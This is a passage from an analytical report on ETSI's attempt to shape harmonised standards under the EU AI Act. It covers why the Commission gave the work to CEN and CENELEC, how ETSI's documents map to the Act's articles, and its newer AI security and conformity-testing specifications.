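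The last activity, **cognitive management**, is the vaguest. It would turn existing studies into technical requirements on eleven subjects, from network architecture and language processing to bias and ethics. SAI reports on four of them (explaining AI, privacy, tracing models and security testing) were already in preparation. The paper's stated purpose is to make AI behave as a communications manager expects, "without surprises and within the law". The paper doesn't explain how one activity would achieve this for such different subjects.

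### The role ETSI sought

Mueck and colleagues expected all three recognised European bodies to write standards for the AI Act, including harmonised ones. ETSI would help to provide three things that they considered necessary for trust in AI:

1. Metrics, which state what to measure and, where possible, what threshold to reach.
2. Test procedures, which show how to measure it and can reveal what a developer needs to improve.
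3. Evaluation of the final model, which could serve to "certify" a certain level of robustness or security.

This was a sensible role for an organisation with a long record in testing. It fits Article 15 better than Articles 11 and 17, which are about paperwork and procedures. But ETSI had little to build on in 2022. Its listed documents on testing AI were reports, one of them a draft, and the ENISA study found that the necessary metrics were incomplete everywhere.

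The paper predicts that the EU will set the standard for managing AI worldwide and that ETSI "will seek to spearhead that global reach". It supports aligning market-access rules across regions so that manufacturers would not need a different design for each. An annex compares four articles of the draft Act with the US *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of principles that the White House published in October 2022. For example, it pairs human oversight with the American principle of human alternatives and fallback. The comparison shows that the two texts shared some broad aims, but companies would need agreement on detailed tests before they could sell one design in both markets.

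The paper also invites companies and others to join ETSI's work and so directly influence the technical requirements and tests behind the Act. That influence depended on the Commission including ETSI in its request. The paper describes ETSI as "available for a close collaboration" if a request came, although a notice on the last page states that the paper is not an official position of ETSI or its members. Even with a request, ETSI's technical committees would first have had to take over the subjects of eleven of the 27 listed documents, including the ENI architecture and all of SAI's reports. Those documents came from industry specification groups, which ETSI's rules exclude from work on such requests.

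## How the AI Act standards went to other bodies, and what ETSI did next

The European Commission's draft standardisation request of 5 December 2022 named only CEN and CENELEC. As the French news site ActuIA reported, the Commission had previously included all three recognised bodies in its plans for the AI Act. In its white paper, published on 21 December, ETSI still expected all three to take part. ETSI may have finished the text before it knew of the draft.

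The final request followed on 22 May 2023, again to CEN and CENELEC alone. The AI Act was still a proposal, so the Commission could ask only for "European standards" in support of its AI policy. Once the Act was law, the Commission wanted harmonised standards and needed a new text for the request. In January 2025 it planned to amend the 2023 request (European Commission, *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215*, 2025), but it then decided to replace it (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request*, 2025).

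By then ETSI had turned SAI, its group on AI security, into a technical committee that was eligible for such work, but the Commission still didn't assign it to ETSI. The 2025 decision covers the same ten subjects as before, from risk management to conformity assessment, and gives ETSI only a small part. CEN and CENELEC must report every three months, including on how they have taken ETSI's work into account, "as appropriate". That wording leaves them a lot of room to decide that a particular ETSI document isn't suitable.

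### Why the Commission left ETSI out

The Commission's documents only partly explain why it chose CEN and CENELEC. Its 2025 decision presents the choice as a continuation of work the two bodies had already started, which doesn't explain why the Commission originally chose them.

The Commission made its clearest complaint about ETSI in its February 2022 strategy on standardisation. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) quotes the Commission's concern that decision-making in the European bodies, "in particular in ETSI", gave "an uneven voting power to certain corporate interests". According to the Commission, some multinationals had acquired more votes than the bodies that represent all stakeholders. It proposed amending the 2012 regulation on standardisation, and EU lawmakers adopted the amendment on 14 December 2022, nine days after the date of the draft request. Under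 the amended regulation, only representatives of national standards organisations may take the decisions on standards that the Commission has requested.

The timing suggests that concern about votes led to ETSI's omission, but this is an inference. Hennessy and Mügge write that the Commission "deliberately demoted" ETSI in the AI request, citing a December 2022 news report. They also found that EU and EFTA funding for ETSI fell from just over €3 million in 2021 to just under €1.5 million in 2023. Nobody has publicly explained the cut, so it is weak evidence of a wider dispute.

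Corporate votes are probably not the whole explanation. The amended regulation dealt with that problem, and ETSI changed its rules in response, yet the Commission left ETSI out again in 2025. That year it did include ETSI in its request for the Cyber Resilience Act. The title of a later draft amendment, *Commission Implementing Decision amending Commission Implementing Decision C(2025)618 on a standardisation request* (2026), names all three bodies. The Commission was therefore willing to let ETSI write harmonised standards on product security.

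Another possible reason, also an inference, is that JTC 21 had existed since 2021 and could draw on the many AI standards that the international bodies ISO and IEC were already writing. CEN and CENELEC have long-standing agreements that let them adopt ISO and IEC standards.

Bitkom, the German digital industry association, welcomed the Commission's early start but objected to ETSI's exclusion. It pointed out that EU law recognises ETSI as one of three standards bodies, and it expected "very negative consequences" for a major part of European industry and its adoption of AI. Recognition allows the Commission to send ETSI a request but doesn't oblige it to. The harm depends on whether ETSI's members can contribute their expertise to JTC 21 in another way.

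ETSI defended its procedures without directly contesting the decision. In *AI Act mapping and gap analysis to ETSI workplan*, a technical report of May 2025, ETSI (2025) argues that its membership is diverse enough to meet the Act's expectations for standards-writing. Its technical bodies generally decide the content of a document by consensus rather than weighted votes, and small firms can get support to attend. ETSI also mentions its new rules on voting and participation for work requested by the EU. These points are reasonable, but a company with many votes may still influence a consensus if everyone knows a vote could follow.

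Concerns about corporate influence continued after the work moved to JTC 21. JTC 21 has more than 1,000 experts, and many of those from industry work for large technology companies, which take part through national standards organisations. According to Hennessy and Mügge, civil society groups complain that these companies have taken over the process and that it lacks transparency. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the development of the standards in September 2025, and in November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

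### Working with JTC 21

A cooperation agreement lets ETSI and JTC 21 each nominate experts to attend the other's related meetings. In slides from February 2024, Mueck, then chair of both ETSI's board and its AI coordination group, reported that ETSI's experts were taking part in JTC 21's working groups. ETSI was also recommending its own documents for JTC 21 to cite. In 2023, for example, SAI asked that any JTC 21 work on transparency refer to SAI's report on explaining AI.

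If a harmonised standard cited an ETSI specification as a requirement, companies might have to follow that specification to get the presumption of conformity. ETSI could then affect compliance with the Act without writing the standard, but JTC 21 would decide whether to cite the specification. In 2025, ETSI wrote only that nothing "should" prevent JTC 21 from citing its documents, and gave no example of a citation.

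Hennessy and Mügge counted the AI standards that the main organisations had published or were developing on 1 November 2025.

| Organisation | AI standards | Link to harmonised standards for the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| CEN and CENELEC (JTC 21) | 40 | 31 designated as harmonised standards |
| ETSI | 56 | None known |
| ISO and IEC | 82 | About 20 contribute to JTC 21's harmonised standards |

The totals are approximate. Hennessy and Mügge found ETSI's documents by searching its catalogue for "Artificial Intelligence", which would return reports as well as specifications. Most of the 56 documents concern telecoms, networks or cybersecurity. None is a harmonised standard, but this is little evidence of their quality because the Commission had not asked ETSI for any.

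### ETSI's comparison with the final Act

ETSI's May 2025 report goes through the final Act article by article. It is meant to cover the work of all ETSI's groups, but SAI wrote it, and most of the documents it matches to the Act are about security. The GANA and ENI network architectures, which appeared often in the 2022–2023 lists, are missing from the entries for the main high-risk requirements. The report mentions ENI only in an overview of ETSI's history with AI.

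| Article | What ETSI lists in 2025 | Gap that ETSI states |
|---|---|---|
| 9 Risk management | Security controls for AI; its method for analysing threats; a report on assessing product risks | None |
| 10 Data | A specification on explaining AI; reports on data supply and on tracing models | Covers the article only "in part" |
| 11 Technical documentation | A survey of standards from many organisations | None |
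| 12 Record-keeping | A security framework that can protect logs from tampering | None |
| 13 Transparency | The specification on explaining AI | None |
| 14 Human oversight | No document | Still studying how to apply safety engineering to AI |
| 15 Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | The specification on explaining AI, as an "initial requirement" | Metrics are only "gaining interest" |
| 17 Quality management | Security controls | None |

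For transparency, the new match is much closer than the old one. TS 104 224, on explaining AI, started as an SAI report in March 2023 and became a specification two years later. It tells developers what to document. The provider of a recruitment program, for instance, would have to explain in lay terms what the program is for and what part AI plays in it. The provider would also have to state where the training data came from, how it checked that the source was authentic, what the data were for and who is liable for correcting errors.

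The same specification is less useful for Article 10, which requires the data themselves to meet quality criteria. TS 104 224 "strongly recommends", but doesn't require, documenting how the developer judged the quality of the data, including how it found and corrected bias. The recruitment firm could therefore follow the mandatory parts of the specification without showing that its data fairly represent the people who apply.

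TS 104 224 is also in some tension with Article 12, which requires a system to log events automatically. TS 104 224 warns that a detailed record of every decision could overload a fast system, and recommends making the reasons for decisions clear. The concern is sensible for a network that adjusts its radio settings many times a second, but a provider would still need to work out which events the law requires it to log.

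The gap on human oversight is the most serious. ETSI notes that Article 14 may keep some autonomous systems off the market, particularly agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks on its own. It suggests that functional safety, the engineering discipline of keeping systems safe when something goes wrong, might allow "reasonable oversight" without a person directly involved in each decision. An automatic shutdown could limit the damage from a faulty agent, but it wouldn't by itself let a person understand what the agent was doing, and the law requires that people can oversee the system effectively. The entry for Article 14 doesn't mention the human factors work that ETSI had planned in 2022.

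The report is inconsistent on Article 15. An earlier chapter says that SAI's documents may meet the article, but the article-by-article table describes metrics for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as a subject still gaining interest. The second description is more convincing, because a provider can hardly show that it has reached an "appropriate level" of accuracy without a way to measure it.

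ETSI also claims to be active on all 12 topics in a table from its Technology Radar of late 2023. The table shows 16 groups working on AI, and ETSI reads it as showing strong involvement in every topic except two: trustworthiness and explainability, and performance indicators and conformance. For trustworthiness and explainability, ETSI cites SAI's work on explaining AI and the work of its own testing committee. For performance indicators and conformance, it calls its group on electronic signatures "extremely active" but doesn't explain what that group does to measure AI. The claim to be active on every topic is easy to meet, because a group can be active on a topic without having set any requirements.

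A separate table matches SAI's documents to the Act, often very loosely. The table lists eight documents, including a report on deepfakes, as applying to "All" of the Act. Of the 13 listed documents that SAI had published since becoming a technical committee, only three are specifications and the rest are reports. ETSI cautions that following a listed document does not fully assure compliance with the matching article.

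According to the report, SAI had started no work specifically for the Act apart from the report itself, and none in response to the Commission's request. ETSI was "not active in preparing" harmonised standards for the Act but offered to assist the bodies that were.

### New specifications and the earlier plans

Two specifications from 2025 and 2026 set out requirements or methods that companies can use. TS 104 223, from April 2025, contains 13 principles for securing AI, from design to the disposal of data and models. ETSI developed it from the same British code of practice as EN 304 223, its European Standard on the subject. ETSI says the principle on secure design is much more detailed than the Act. ETSI also matches a principle on human responsibility to Article 14, although a security standard is unlikely to cover everything that article requires. Neither document gives a presumption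 of conformity under the AI Act.

The other specification, TS 104 008, comes from the testing committee's AI group and deals with systems that change after deployment. ETSI (2026) announced it in January 2026 as a method for continuous conformity assessment. A provider turns a legal requirement into something measurable and writes it in a form software can read. The software then keeps collecting evidence from the running system and reports when the system no longer meets the requirement.

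The recruitment provider could, for example, track how often its program rejects qualified women and qualified men. If the two rates move apart after the model is retrained, an automatic check could raise an alarm within hours, whereas a yearly audit might miss the problem for months. This offers a practical answer to how to certify a model that keeps learning, which the 2020 paper had left open. But the method depends on choosing the right measure and limit. A program could pass every check on these rejection rates and still treat older applicants unfairly if nobody measures how it treats them.

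It is harder to say which of these documents came from the plans of 2022–2023. In February 2024, Mueck still listed all five activities as ongoing or planned. The clearest results are four SAI documents that the white paper had itself named under "cognitive management":

- explaining AI: a report in March 2023, then TS 104 224 in March 2025
- tracing models: a report in February 2024
- privacy: a report in April 2024
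- security testing: a report in July 2024

Other ETSI documents fit the plans, but ETSI doesn't present them as results of those plans. TS 104 050 defines common terms for AI threats and aligns its vocabulary with that of CEN and ISO, which would suit the planned glossary. TS 104 008 resembles the planned work on testing-based conformity assessment, but ETSI's announcement of it doesn't mention the white paper.

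### JTC 21's delays and ETSI's hopes for a larger role

JTC 21 fell so far behind that its parent organisations, CEN and CENELEC, changed its procedures. They announced in October that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Hennessy and Mügge call such measures unprecedented and report that American and European members expressed concern about them. They add that the Commission would have gone well beyond its formal role if it had pressed for this step, though they don't claim to know that it did.

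By mid-October 2026, the quality management standard EN 18286 had become the first to give companies a presumption of conformity under the Act. Quality management is one of the ten subjects in the Commission's request, and the 2025 version of the request expires on 28 February 2027. JTC 21 had the legal task that ETSI wanted, but the standards were still slow to write. ETSI might have added useful expertise on security and testing, though its gaps on oversight and metrics suggest it would have struggled with some of the same subjects.

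ETSI has continued to seek more of this work. In June, Preiss and Newman (2026) reported in *ETSI chief eyes larger AI role as EU grapples with standards gap* that ETSI's head, Jan Ellsberger, argued the EU's AI rules will succeed only if someone translates them into standards that companies can use to build and test products.

The Cyber Resilience Act may give ETSI an indirect role sooner than a new AI request would. Poireault (2026), in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*, reported in August that ETSI had started the approval process for 17 standards under the Act. Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can now also satisfy the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. If the Commission cites ETSI's standards in the Official Journal, some AI providers could use them to meet those requirements, but they would still need other standards for accuracy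 and robustness.
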